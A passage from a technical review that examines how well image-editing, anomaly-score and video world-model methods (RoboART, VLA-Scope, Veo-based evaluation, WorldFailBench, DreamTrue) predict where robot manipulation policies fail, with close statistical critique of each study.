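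The results also depend on choices that a tester would have to make beforehand. Majumdar and colleagues used k = 5 and 3,000 training images for the hybrid policy, and k = 10 and 500 images for the plain one. Across all the combinations they tried, the rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for the hybrid policy and from 0.17 to 0.75 for the plain one, and the combinations used for the main results are near the top of both ranges. A tester with a new policy and no trials in changed conditions wouldn't know which combination to use. The threshold and every prediction also depend on the nominal success rate, whose 95% interval after 30 trials runs from about 0.48 to 0.82.

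The prediction for table height was the most striking success, but it may mix the effects of height and colour. To imitate a change in height, the program recolours the mat and then zooms in on the table. Colour can matter a great deal to this policy, since a blue background was among the three changes with the lowest predicted success. If the table in the real test also had a new colour, its height may not explain the whole fall to 10%. Otherwise, part of the predicted harm may come from a colour change that wasn't in the real test.

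### Collecting data for the worst predictions

For the hybrid policy, RoboART predicted the lowest success rates under blue lighting, at the new table height and on the blue background. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 more demonstrations in each of these conditions, which took around an hour per condition, and continued training the policy on a mixture of 80% old and 20% new data. Its success rate there rose two- to sevenfold. A sevenfold rise means the starting rate was at most about 14%. The success rate also rose two- to fivefold under the other coloured lights and backgrounds, for which they had collected no extra demonstrations.

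These are large gains for a few hours of work, but the experiment doesn't compare them with the gains from 300 demonstrations in other conditions. Because the benefit spread from blue to red and green, other colours might have worked just as well.

*Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (Zha, Badithela and colleagues, 2025), which Majumdar co-wrote, does compare ways of choosing. One method collects all the new demonstrations for the factor with the lowest measured success rate. With 100 new demonstrations in each of five simulated tasks, this raised the average success rate to 58.5%, compared with 55.4% for dividing the demonstrations equally among the factors. But the better method varied, even between versions of the same task. In one version of a task that involves pulling a cube with a tool, targeting the worst factor gave 83.1% and equal division 56.6%. In another version,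 targeting the worst factor gave 62.5% and equal division 78.5%.

A likely reason is that the factor on which a policy does worst isn't always the one where more data helps most. Zha and colleagues estimate the improvement directly. They retrain the policy several times with different amounts of the existing data for a pair of factors, then fit the curve

success rate = 1 − a(n + m)ᵇ, with a > 0 and b < 0.

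Here n is the number of demonstrations that vary those two factors, and m is the number of remaining demonstrations. Collecting new data for the pair whose curve is predicted to rise most gave an average success rate of 66.9%.

To avoid running the robot for every point on the curve, they also tried replacing the success rate with the similarity between the policy's embeddings of training images and its embeddings of opening images from the target conditions. This measure is much like RoboART's. The table shows success rates after 100 new demonstrations.

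| How the new data was chosen | Pick and place | Peg insertion | Pulling a cube with a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 64.3% | 49.5% | 78.5% |
| Lowest success rate | 65.9% | 52.7% | 62.5% |
| Curves from measured success | 64.4% | 57.9% | 83.4% |
| Curves from embedding similarity | 74.1% | 53.3% | 73.4% |

The embedding version did worse than equal division in the third task, although Zha and colleagues describe it as consistently better than the simpler strategies. It still looks like a reasonable way to choose what data to collect, where a mistake wastes a few hours. The consequences of a mistake could be much worse if it were used to predict where a robot can be installed.

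Retraining also changes the policy's embedding, so the tester has to recalculate the scores and the threshold. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot systems, adds that an updated policy may reach states outside the data used to calibrate a predictor. The tester then needs to validate the predictions again, even if the predictor hasn't changed.

### Real photographs instead of edited ones

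The errors in RoboART's predictions could come from unrealistic edits or from the anomaly score. To separate the two, Majumdar and colleagues repeated the predictions with real opening images from the roughly 20 episodes they had run under each change.

| | Hybrid policy | Plain diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Rank correlation, real images | 0.6 | 0.8 |
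| Average error, edited images | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Average error, real images | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The average error for the hybrid policy doubled when real images replaced the edited ones, though it should have fallen if the edits were the main problem. As Majumdar and colleagues point out, 20 images give a noisier anomaly rate than 100, but chance in both the images and the trials would account for an average error of only about 0.13. Errors in the edits and errors in the score may have partly cancelled each other in the main test, and there is no reason to expect them to do so with another robot.

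For the plain policy, the usual threshold flagged most of the real images from changed conditions as anomalous, far more than the policy's success rate warranted. Majumdar and colleagues suspect that 70 held-out images were too few for an embedding of more than 260,000 numbers. They corrected the threshold by hand, recalculating it as if the policy's nominal success rate were 80%, which moved it from the 47th to the 57th smallest of the 70 scores. The average error of 0.21 was calculated after this correction. A tester who had never run the robot in the changed conditions couldn't have known that the threshold needed moving, or how far. The corrected threshold also implies a success rate of about 80% in nominal conditions, where the policy actually succeeds 65% of the time.

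### What the opening image leaves out

Some edits are unrealistic. Coloured light in a real room changes the shadows, but the edited images keep the old ones. The program also edits the overhead and wrist images separately, so an added object's shape or position may be inconsistent between them. That inconsistency alone might put the pair far from the training data and lead RoboART to predict a failure because of an editing flaw. Majumdar and colleagues suggest editing a three-dimensional model of the scene instead, which would keep the views consistent.

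Better image editing won't help with factors the camera can't see. If someone fills a can with sand, the opening image doesn't change, so the prediction stays at 65% even if the arm can no longer lift the can. The same applies to an invisible slippery coating. A simulator can easily vary mass and friction, the two factors in ROBOGATE's failure map. However, simulated camera images usually differ a lot from real ones, so a simulator is less suitable for a policy that relies on its cameras.

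RoboART also uses only images from the first moment of each episode. A bin that is harmless in the opening image may block the wrist camera once the arm reaches down beside it. Majumdar and colleagues propose editing images from several moments, but the arm in those images would still move as it does without the bin.

### Unusual input and failure: VLA-Scope

RoboART's weakest step is inferring failure from anomaly. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) treat anomaly detection and failure prediction as separate problems and score them separately. They ran OpenVLA on ten simulated LIBERO-Spatial tasks, with 500 normal starts and 1,400 with one of seven changes, such as a different camera position, lighting or object layout. One classifier used the opening image and the instruction to judge whether the input was unusual. A second estimated the risk of failure during the episode from the type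 of change, the robot's actions so far and the policy's internal activations.

The first classifier distinguished changed inputs from normal ones with an AUC of 0.945. A simple nearest-neighbour cosine distance, very similar to RoboART's score, reached 0.818. Predicting which changed episodes would fail was harder, and the second classifier's AUC was 0.685 after ten actions and 0.850 after sixty. Both classifiers were tested on tasks missing from their training data, but that data included all seven types of change.

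Of the 1,400 episodes with changed inputs, 649 failed, so predicting failure for every changed input would be wrong 54% of the time. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% for changed layouts to 77.5% for changed cameras.

The policy failed more often on unusual inputs. The first classifier flagged 1,184 of the changed starts as unusual, and the policy failed on 51% of these, compared with 21% (45 of 216) of the unflagged starts. The flag is still a poor predictor of failure, because the classifier flagged 77% of the successes as well as 93% of the failures, for a balanced accuracy of 58%.

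The classifier flagged every start with a changed camera and 61% of those with a changed layout, so RoboART's formula, one minus the flagged share, would predict success rates of 0% and 39%. These predictions are in the right order but far too low, since OpenVLA succeeded in 22.5% and 72.5% of these episodes. This is a harsh test, because RoboART would match the classifier's threshold to OpenVLA's normal success rate, and Zhu and colleagues didn't. A higher threshold would raise both predictions, but one threshold might not suit both types of change.

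RoboART's task is easier in one respect, because it predicts an average for each condition, while the second classifier in *VLA-Scope* predicts individual episodes. The two sets of results are compatible, since a score can rank conditions well without identifying which episodes will fail within each one.

*VLA-Scope*'s predictions improve as the robot moves, partly because the robot's actions provide evidence that the opening image lacks. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) also found that actions improve prediction. Their monitor raises an alarm only when the observations are unusual and the policy's proposed actions are uncertain. Across three simulated and two real tasks, its balanced accuracy was 0.67 with observations alone, 0.74 with actions alone and 0.78 with both. Like RoboART's, its conformal guarantee limits false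 alarms in successful nominal episodes but not missed failures, since limiting those would require examples of failure.

Monitors of this kind also depend on calibration data that resembles the conditions of use. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added episodes recorded under deliberately changed conditions to a failure detector's training and calibration data. On a real arm, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.75 to 0.81 for one policy and from 0.41 to 0.54 for another. Predicting failure every time would have scored 0.77 and 0.73, so the improved detector was only slightly better than that for the first policy and clearly worse for the second. Collecting the added episodes also requires running the policy in changed conditions, which RoboART is meant to avoid.

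RoboART could still use the policy's actions without moving the robot. A tester could give the policy each edited image several times and check whether the proposed movements agree. This check would miss policies that are consistently wrong, like the ones that kept reaching for the place where an object had stood in training. To find out what a proposed movement would lead to, the tester has to simulate what happens next in the edited scene, as *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) does with a video model.

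## Running the policy inside a video model: Gemini Robotics and Veo

RoboART edits the opening image, and a video model can generate the images that would follow it. A world model is a model that predicts what a robot will observe, given its actions. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team, which includes Majumdar, ran robot policies inside generated video for eight seconds at a time and compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

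### From video generator to simulator

The team started with Veo 2, a Google model that makes videos from written descriptions. Veo works on a compressed form of video. It begins with random noise and removes it in steps until a clear video remains.

A written description such as "a robot picks up a banana" doesn't specify where the gripper goes, so it can't be used to test a policy. The team therefore trained Veo further on a large collection of robot recordings. The resulting model takes the current camera image and a sequence of future robot poses, and generates the images the cameras would record as the robot moved through those poses.

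The robot in these experiments, ALOHA 2, has two arms and four cameras: one above the table, one at the side and one on each wrist. If Veo generated each view separately, a mug might be upright in one and on its side in another, so the team tiled the four images into one frame and trained Veo to generate them together.

At the start of an episode, the policy receives the four opening images and an instruction, and outputs one second of movement (50 actions). Veo generates the matching second of video, and the policy uses the new images to choose its next movements. An eight-second episode takes about eight rounds.

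This arrangement is called a closed loop because each action affects what the policy sees next. If the arm nudges a mug to the left, the next images should show the mug further left, and the policy may or may not correct its reach. RoboART edits a single image, so it can't capture this feedback.

The prediction now depends on Veo as well as the policy. Factors the cameras can't capture remain a problem, as they were for RoboART. Veo also receives the poses the policy commands, which a real arm may not reach. When the edge of a low table stops the arm, the generated video is right only if Veo has learned to show the collision.

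### Asking about an object the robot has never handled

Suppose a policy can pass a banana from one gripper to the other and put it in a bowl, and a tester wants to know whether it could do the same with a pink kitchen brush. The tester describes the change in words, and an image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, adds the brush to the overhead photograph. A separately trained version of Veo 2 generates the side and wrist views from the edited photograph. The tester then changes the instruction to mention the brush, runs the policy for eight seconds and watches the video to decide whether it succeeded.

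Views derived from one edited picture are more likely to be consistent with each other than views edited separately, as in RoboART, but they can still be wrong. For example, an overhead photograph shows little of how high the brush stands off the table, so the wrist views may give it a shape that the real brush doesn't have.

In the team's video of this case, the arm headed for the banana. In a significant portion of the failures with new objects, the policy similarly went to a familiar object instead of the one named in the instruction. An engineer who sees this can collect demonstrations with unfamiliar objects, whereas with only a success rate they might have suspected the grip. Generated video should also show this kind of failure fairly well, because it depends on where the arm goes rather than on whether the fingers hold the object.

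### Ranking eight policies in familiar scenes

The team first tested the system in nominal conditions, with eight versions of a VLA policy called Gemini Robotics On-Device. The tests covered five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The scenes differed in the positions of the objects, the other items on the table and the background. Some instructions were reworded, misspelt, translated or made more specific. For every combination, the video began from the same opening images as a real episode, and people judged each generated episode a success or a failure.

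The policies that did better on the real robots also did better in the videos, and the relationship was close to a straight line. To measure how well the two rankings agreed, the team used the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which penalises a reversed pair according to how far apart the two policies really are. If Rᵢ is policy i's real success rate,

MMRV = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · vᵢⱼ,

where vᵢⱼ is 1 if the videos and the real trials put policies i and j in different orders, and 0 otherwise. So for each policy, one finds the largest real gap that the videos reversed, and then averages these gaps over all n policies.

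Suppose three policies have success rates of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.55 in reality and 0.50, 0.30 and 0.35 in the videos. The second and third policies are in the wrong order in the video ranking, and their real rates differ by 0.05, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3 ≈ 0.03. If the first and second policies had been reversed instead, it would have been (0.20 + 0.20 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.13, and with a perfect ranking it would have been 0.

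All three invented video rates are far below the real ones, but neither the MMRV nor the team's other measure, the Pearson correlation, reflects this. The correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, whatever the line's slope or height, so halving every predicted rate would leave it unchanged.

Both measures suit a developer choosing the best of several policies. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), which describes a world model built for testing policies, also uses correlation across policies as its main measure. But eight versions of one policy are a narrow sample. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, points out that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits an error in the video. A developer with one policy and several possible kitchens instead needs the videos to rank the kitchens.

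### Four kinds of change

For that comparison, the team edited the scenes in four ways and ran five of the policies in them:

- **Background:** a red, green or blue cloth on the table.
- **Small distractor:** an unfamiliar soft toy about 8 to 10 cm in size, such as a penguin.
- **Large distractor:** a soft toy of 25 to 30 cm, such as a polar bear.
- **New object:** something unfamiliar that the robot has to handle, such as a teacup or a toy jeep.

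The team then recreated the edited scenes with real objects, as closely as it could, and ran the same policies on the robots.

The most detailed results are for Policy A, which performed best in nominal conditions. The videos predicted that the distractors would reduce its success rate the least, the coloured cloths more, and the new objects the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, and the MMRV was 0.06.

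The correlation of 0.86 is computed from only four points, one for each kind of change. If two normally distributed quantities are unrelated, four pairs of values are equally likely to give any correlation between −1 and 1, so chance would produce 0.86 or more 7% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to almost 1.

The MMRV of 0.06 also shows that the ranking wasn't perfect. This score is the average of the four conditions' largest reversed gaps, so those gaps add up to 0.24. The biggest must be at least the average, 0.06. It can be at most 0.12, because it counts at least twice in the sum, once for each condition in the reversed pair (ignoring ties). The videos therefore reversed at least one pair of conditions whose real success rates differed by roughly 6 to 12 percentage points.

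That reversal may come from chance variation in the real trials rather than an error in Veo's predictions. If each of the eight policies attempted the 80 nominal combinations once, those trials account for 640 of the total, leaving about 1,000 for 20 combinations of policy and change, or around 50 each. The difference between two success rates measured in 50 trials each is uncertain by up to about 0.2, which could be enough to put two similar conditions in the wrong order.

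I also expect many robotics engineers would guess most of this ranking, since a soft toy that the robot can ignore should matter less than an unfamiliar object that it has to pick up. It is harder to guess whether a coloured cloth does more harm than a large toy, and one policy's results aren't much evidence on that.

The team also compared the five policies with each other under each kind of change. The predictions followed the real success rates well for backgrounds and distractors. With new objects, all five policies did badly, so there was little difference between them to predict.

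An image editor can draw all four changes. The trials didn't vary friction, mass or table height. Changing the table height did the most harm to one of the policies in RoboART's tests. Each of the five tasks also had its own new object, so if the robot failed with the teacup, the cause could have been the cup or the task.

### Predicted success rates that were too low

The policies succeeded less often in the videos than on the real robots, in both the nominal and the changed conditions. A tester therefore can't use a predicted success rate to decide whether a setting belongs to the failure region. At c = 0.5, for example, a setting with a real rate of 0.65 and a predicted rate of 0.40 would wrongly count as a failure.

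One remedy would be to run the robot in a few conditions, fit a line relating predicted success rates to real ones, and use it to correct the other predictions. This works only if Veo's errors lower the predicted success rate about as much in the new conditions as in the old ones. Suppose a policy succeeds on the real robot in 80% of banana episodes and 80% of teacup episodes, but Veo's errors make one in ten of the banana successes and four in ten of the teacup successes look like failures. The predicted rates are then 72% and 48%, and the difference comes entirely from the video.

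Part of the predicted drop with new objects may have come from Veo rather than the policy. The team reports that Veo still has trouble with contact, particularly with small objects, and shows a video in which a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling a different one. The real trials did confirm that new objects were the hardest of the four changes.

Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tended to make tasks easier than they were in reality, so a tester can't assume that generated video will always underestimate how well a policy performs.

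### Hazards that appear only when the robot acts

Generated scenes are especially useful for safety tests because nobody has to put a hand in front of a real robot. The team concentrated on scenes where the danger depends on what the policy does. Other requests, such as pouring bleach over an electronic device, are dangerous whichever policy receives them, and a filter can reject them before the robot moves.

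Each test consisted of a picture and a request. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept only the tests with a hazard, such as a knife, a hot object or a full glass, that could be recognised only from the picture and the request together. The test also had to leave the policy a choice that could go wrong. For example, the request might not specify which of several bottles to take or where on a counter to put something down, or the robot might have to hold an object in a particular way or work close to a person.

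In one generated video, the task was to grab a block quickly, and Policy A touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another, the task was to close a laptop, and the policy shut the lid without first removing a pair of scissors. The team recreated both scenes with real props, and the robot showed the same unsafe behaviour.

Veo's low success rates matter less here because the videos only have to suggest tests for a real robot. Once the robot has closed a laptop on a pair of scissors, we don't need a correlation to show that the policy can do it. A false alarm leads to only one careful trial. But two confirmed cases aren't enough to establish how many of the predicted hazards would recur on a robot or how many real ones the videos missed.

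Google DeepMind has since released newer policies. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a new safety benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the model that plans the robot's work refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when uncertain. The announcement doesn't mention tests in generated video. The model card for the on-device policy (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports safety evaluations and red teaming for particular robots, with measures such as collision rates and performance in unfamiliar conditions.

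According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which cites Ars Technica, DeepMind used its Gemini 4 Argon model to create thousands of simulations from real camera data for training Gemini Robotics 2.5. A policy may have learned to exploit errors in the simulations used to train it, so using them as tests would require care.

### Longer episodes and automatic scoring

Besides contact, the team lists three obstacles to wider use. The episodes last only eight seconds, and keeping four views consistent for a minute or more remains unsolved. People have to watch and score every video, and generating the videos takes a lot of computation.

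Later models run for longer, and *ProWorld* (2026) reports closed-loop tests on tasks that often take more than half a minute. Across 12 combinations of policy and task, its predicted success rates correlated at 0.95 with the real ones, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 for two other world models. Twelve points are much better evidence than four, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.83 to 0.99. Some of the agreement may only reflect differences in task difficulty, which are easier to predict than how one policy will respond to a change in its surroundings.

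Other researchers have replaced the human scorers with vision-language models, which must also detect errors in the video itself. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) instructs Gemini 3.1 Pro to penalise three faults: an object that moves although the gripper never properly touched it, one that keeps moving towards the goal after the gripper has let go, and one that jumps to the goal between frames. The model must state what caused the outcome before giving a verdict, so that it doesn't rely only on a convincing final image.

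The scoring scheme in *RoboWorld* (2026) separates the policy's progress from faults in the video. If the video breaks down while the arm is still approaching the object, the episode scores 1; if it breaks down after contact, it scores 3, or 4 if the robot had nearly succeeded. This would help with the teacup example, where a plain success rate counts Veo's mistakes as policy failures. But the judge still can't determine whether a grasp would have held if the video had continued correctly.

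*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports even closer agreement, with a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions and scored by GPT-5. For each session, its world model receives the opening image and the policy's whole sequence of actions, so the policy never responds to the generated images. The actions appear to come from the real episodes, in which case they already contain clues to the outcome. For example, an arm that goes back for a second grasp has probably missed the first. Such a test can show that a model turns actions into the right video, but testers can't use it for a kitchen where the robot has never run, because they have no recorded actions to replay.

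## Testing whether video models place the failure boundary correctly: WorldFailBench

The Gemini Robotics team judged Veo mainly by whether policies that did better on real robots also did better in generated video. A video model can pass that test and still be wrong about where a policy fails. Suppose a second policy picks up the mug 10 percentage points less often than the first at every table height, and a video model shows the first succeeding in 75% of attempts and the second in 65%, whatever the height. The model ranks the two policies correctly but shows no failure region at c = 0.5, although the first policy really succeeds in only 20% of attempts at a 65 cm table.

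Most tests of world models check whether generated episodes end the same way as real ones. *GigaWorld-1* introduces one called WMBench, in which annotators compared generated episodes with real ones and scored them from 0 to 3. A generated episode gets at least 2 if its outcome matches the real one, even if objects change shape or collide unrealistically. The scores do help identify some bad models. Models that kept the background steadier tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.45), because a model can keep the background steady by ignoring the robot's actions and generating a still picture. Several models that generated good short clips lost track of objects and camera angles over 40 seconds. But a matching outcome doesn't show whether the robot failed for the same reason in both episodes.

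*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares the failures themselves. It runs each policy in a reference environment (a conventional simulator or a real robot) and in a world model, starting from the same image, robot state and instruction. Both runs are closed-loop, so they can diverge.

The seven world models were A2World, BWM, Cosmos-Predict-2.5, Ctrl-World, DreamDojo, DW05 and GE-Sim 2.0. Veo was not among them, so the results can't confirm or refute its predictions.

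### Failing for the wrong reason, at the wrong moment

The reference runs covered ten LIBERO tasks, twenty tasks in RoboTwin (a simulator of two-armed robots), and two tasks on a real G1 humanoid, which swept up rubbish and put clothes in a basket. There were 50 runs for each combination of task and policy, or 6,900 in all. Two experts labelled every failed run with a type and a stage. In a planning failure, the robot goes for the wrong object or does the steps in the wrong order. In an execution failure, it tries the right step but does it incorrectly.

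In one example, the robot picks up a cloth and drops it in the reference run, but in the generated video it tries to pick up the basket. A developer who trusted the video would work on how the policy chooses its target, when the problem is its grip. On RoboTwin, the models' estimates of how often each type of failure occurs were wrong by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. When Zhang and colleagues reran the simulator, the average difference was 6 points.

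The stage of failure was often wrong too. When a policy called FastWAM had to arrange blocks by size, it failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of reference episodes and while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo's videos, the figures were 6% and 46%. All five policies tested failed most often at grasping in the reference episodes and at placing in DreamDojo's videos.

The table shows the RoboTwin results. The first column of figures measures whether policies that succeed more often in the simulator also succeed more often in the videos. The second makes the same comparison for how often each policy fails at a given stage. The last three give the share of boundary pairs for which the model predicted a change in the right direction.

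| World model | Success-rate correlation | Stage correlation | Position | Orientation | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.052 | 55.6% | 30.8% | 28.8% |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 | 49.1% | 59.0% | 42.4% |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 | 61.1% | 35.9% | 75.8% |
| A2World | 0.043 | −0.061 | 68.5% | 41.0% | 45.5% |
| BWM | 0.039 | 0.045 | 68.5% | 25.6% | 36.4% |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | −0.046 | 58.3% | 32.1% | 39.4% |
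| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 | 60.2% | 32.1% | 36.4% |
| Simulator, run again | 0.942 | 0.903 | 100% | 95% | 100% |

DW05 is the best of the seven at comparing success rates, but its stage correlation is almost zero. Each figure averages correlations across five policies over about 20 tasks. If a model's results had nothing to do with the simulator's, that average would usually fall within about 0.22 of zero. DW05's success-rate correlation is far outside that range, while all the stage correlations are inside it. (On RoboTwin, DW05 also received the first few actions of the reference run. But so did BWM, whose success-rate correlation is only 0.039.)

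DW05 is also among the weakest models in the boundary test, with the lowest score for size and the second lowest for position and orientation. A developer who chose it because it ranks policies well would have one of the worst models for finding the conditions in which a policy breaks down.

### Choosing pairs of settings across a boundary

To find boundaries, Zhang and colleagues started from scenes in which a policy succeeds and changed one object's position, orientation or size. On RoboTwin, they moved it by up to 40 cm in steps of 4 cm, turned it by up to 120° in steps of 20°, or scaled it from 0.4 to 2 times its normal size in steps of 0.2. On LIBERO, they used steps half as large. They ran the policy ten times at each step and looked for neighbouring settings whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points.

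WorldFailBench chose 20 such pairs for each factor, or 60 on each platform, froze the list, and recorded which setting in each pair had the higher success rate. It then ran the policy ten more times at every setting with new random seeds. Only these new runs count as the reference, and every pair stays on the list even if its difference shrinks or reverses.

The new runs are necessary because chance alone often produces a 30-point difference between two sets of ten runs. If the true success rate is 50% at both settings, the number of successes will differ by at least three in 26% of comparisons. A scan of 21 positions contains 20 neighbouring pairs, so it would find about five boundaries that don't exist. For those pairs, a world model that correctly predicted no change would appear to be wrong by an average of 37 points. Selecting pairs with large differences also exaggerates the differences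 that are real. The new runs are independent of those used to select the pairs, so on average they remove the exaggeration.

Each world model then ran the same policy ten times at both settings of every pair. Let Δ be the success rate at the first setting minus the rate at the second. The benchmark uses two measures:

- order accuracy, the share of pairs for which Δ has the same sign in the reference and the world model (no change counts as wrong);
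- gap error, the average of |Δ_ref − Δ_wm|.

In one pair, a policy called LingBot-VLA-v2 succeeds every time when a bottle is turned to −60° and fails every time at −80°, so Δ_ref is 1. A2World and GE-Sim 2.0 correctly predict that the success rate falls, but only by 20 percentage points, so their gap error is 0.80. One model predicts no change, for a gap error of 1. The other four predict that the policy does better at −80°, so their gap errors are above 1.

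### Little better than tossing a coin

The highest order accuracy was 68.5% for position, 59.0% for orientation and 75.8% for size. These figures overstate the models' ability, because each is the best of seven models' scores on only 20 pairs. If seven people tossed a coin for each of 20 pairs, the luckiest would get about 65% right on average. The seven models averaged 60% for position, 37% for orientation and 44% for size. A score below 50% doesn't mean that a model was worse than a coin, since a model can also predict "no change", which a coin never does. But a tester couldn't rely on these models to identify the riskier of two neighbouring settings.

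The models also underestimated how much the success rate changed in 400 of 420 comparisons (seven models on 60 pairs). Zhang and colleagues note that these comparisons aren't independent, because all the models were tested on the same pairs. They conclude that a policy looks less sensitive to its surroundings in generated video than it really is.

That conclusion holds for the tested pairs, but a small change can have more than one cause. If a model reversed one outcome in five at random, a fall from 100% to 0% would become a fall from 80% to 20%. The model may also put the boundary in the wrong place. If the policy in the video still succeeds at −80° and starts to fail at −100°, the boundary is only 20° off, but the model gets the same score as one with no boundary. An engineer could allow for a 20° error with a safety margin, but no margin helps if the boundary is missing. To distinguish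 these cases, someone would have to run the world models along the whole scan, as was done for the reference.

The boundary test also took place entirely in simulation, so even a video model with a perfect score might misplace the boundary for a real robot. ROBOGATE's map has the same limitation. The policies worked from a single camera view, with any wrist-camera inputs left blank or masked, and they might fail at different settings when using all their cameras.

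### A reference that repeats itself too well

To measure how much of the gap error comes from chance, Zhang and colleagues compared two batches of reference runs. On RoboTwin, the gap error between batches was 0.005 for position, 0.010 for orientation and 0.020 for size. An error of 0.005 over 20 pairs is equivalent to one extra success at one setting in one batch of ten runs. That is remarkably little, since two independent batches would give a gap error of about 0.10 even if every pair had success rates of 95% and 5%.

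According to the benchmark's appendices, both batches were run after the list was frozen, and neither reuses the runs that selected the pairs, which rules out the simplest explanation. So almost every RoboTwin setting probably produces the same outcome every time. This is plausible because the scene stays fixed from run to run, and the three example pairs in the appendices all go from 100% to 0%. Ten runs of such a scene therefore provide little more information than one. The boundary may also be specific to that exact arrangement of objects, and could shift if a different object moved by a centimetre.

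LIBERO is harder to explain. Two of the models never predicted the right direction for changes in position. When a predicted change is zero or has the wrong sign, the gap error is at least as large as the real change. Both models had a gap error of 0.528, so the average real change can't have been much more than 0.53, and many settings must have had success rates somewhere between 0% and 100%. Such rates vary from batch to batch; at a true rate of 70%, for example, two batches of ten differ by 16 points on average. Even if a third of the pairs were drops from 100% to 0% and the rest were drops from 100% to 70%, chance would produce a gap error of about 0.11, but the reported figure is 0.035.

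The two batches may have shared some randomness. The appendices state that the seeds were new, but not what the seeds controlled. If the runs that selected the pairs shared that randomness too, the fresh estimates would correct less of the exaggeration than they should.

The world models' errors are larger than chance alone would explain. Chance adds the most error when every success rate is 50%, and even then a perfect world model would have a gap error of about 0.25. The lowest error for any model and factor was 0.459.

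### Too optimistic, or just insensitive?

A common explanation for such errors is that world models are biased toward showing robots succeed. In a case from *MiraBench* (2026), the instruction describes a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but the generated video shows a clean grasp and lift. *MiraBench* attributes this to training data in which robots mostly succeed. Automatic scoring can also make results look better than they are. The vision-language model that scores *RoboWorld*'s videos rated about 100 generated episodes about one point higher than people did, on a scale from 0 to 5.

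But optimism doesn't explain the results on LIBERO, where order accuracy ranged from 0% to 17.5%. In one pair, a policy puts a book in a desk caddy every time when the book is turned by 40° and 70% of the time at 50°. Three of the models showed it failing every time at both angles, so they missed the drop in success. In another task, DreamDojo showed the policies failing to grasp a tin of soup in at least 98% of episodes, when the true failure rate was 18% to 36%.

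Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, call the underlying problem failure insensitivity. They studied Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future images along with a value that should be high if the robot is going to succeed. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations from LIBERO-Goal, another group of LIBERO tasks, and ran the altered sequences in the simulator to see which failed. The model gave a value above 0.5 to 79% of the 484 failing sequences. The average value was 0.601 for failing sequences and 0.603 for successful ones. On LIBERO-10, the model gave high values to only 2.5% of failing sequences, but it also gave low values to 99.7% of successful ones. Its values were generally too high on one group of tasks and too low on the other, and they barely distinguished success from failure on either.

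A short proof shows how training data can allow this. Suppose the data contain only one action sequence for each starting scene x, so that the action is a function of the scene, a = g(x). Take any model f(x, a) that predicts the outcome from the scene and the action. The simpler model

h(x) = f(x, g(x))

makes identical predictions on all the training data and ignores what the robot does. If every video of a mug on a table shows the arm closing on the handle and the mug rising, a model can learn that mugs rise. Adding failures from other scenes doesn't necessarily help, since the model can learn which scenes end badly. Xu and colleagues don't claim that this is what happened inside the released models, only that such data don't force a model to learn the effects of actions.

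### Rewarding plausible videos: DreamTrue

The direct remedy is to train on more failures. About half of the WMBench recordings come from robots controlled by a policy, and these include both successes and failures. But real failures take time to collect, so in *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) try to improve their world model without collecting new ones. They take a recorded movement, shift the point where the gripper ends up, and have the world model generate a video of the altered movement. No real video exists for comparison, but some mistakes are obvious, such as an object that rises although the gripper missed it. They trained a vision-language model on human labels to spot these defects, then used its judgments as a reward to train the world model further.

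On 160 altered movements, the share of videos with a faulty interaction between robot and object fell from 48% to 6%, according to three human annotators. Li and colleagues also tested whether the finished model, DreamTrue, predicts success rates. They gave it the recorded actions from 240 simulated RoboTwin episodes by four policies, and people judged the resulting videos. DreamTrue's predicted success rates were off by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.9 for Ctrl-World. Of the 144 episodes that failed in simulation, DreamTrue showed 12 as successes and Ctrl-World showed 26. Because these are two different models, the comparison doesn't measure how much the extra training helped.

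The improvement is probably real, since DreamTrue got 16 fewer outcomes wrong and the standard error of that difference is at most about 8. But the test is easier than a closed-loop one, because recorded actions can reveal the outcome.

The reward also penalises only impossible events, so it can miss a wrong outcome that is physically possible, which matters near a failure boundary. When a gripper closes on the edge of a slippery mug, for example, a video in which the mug rises and one in which it slips can look equally natural. GE-Sim 2.0's results suggest that this is a real limitation. Only 7.5% of its videos had faulty interactions in the same test of altered movements, almost as few as DreamTrue's, but on RoboTwin it predicted the right direction for only 42% to 59% of the boundary pairs.

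### Replaying demonstrations until they fail

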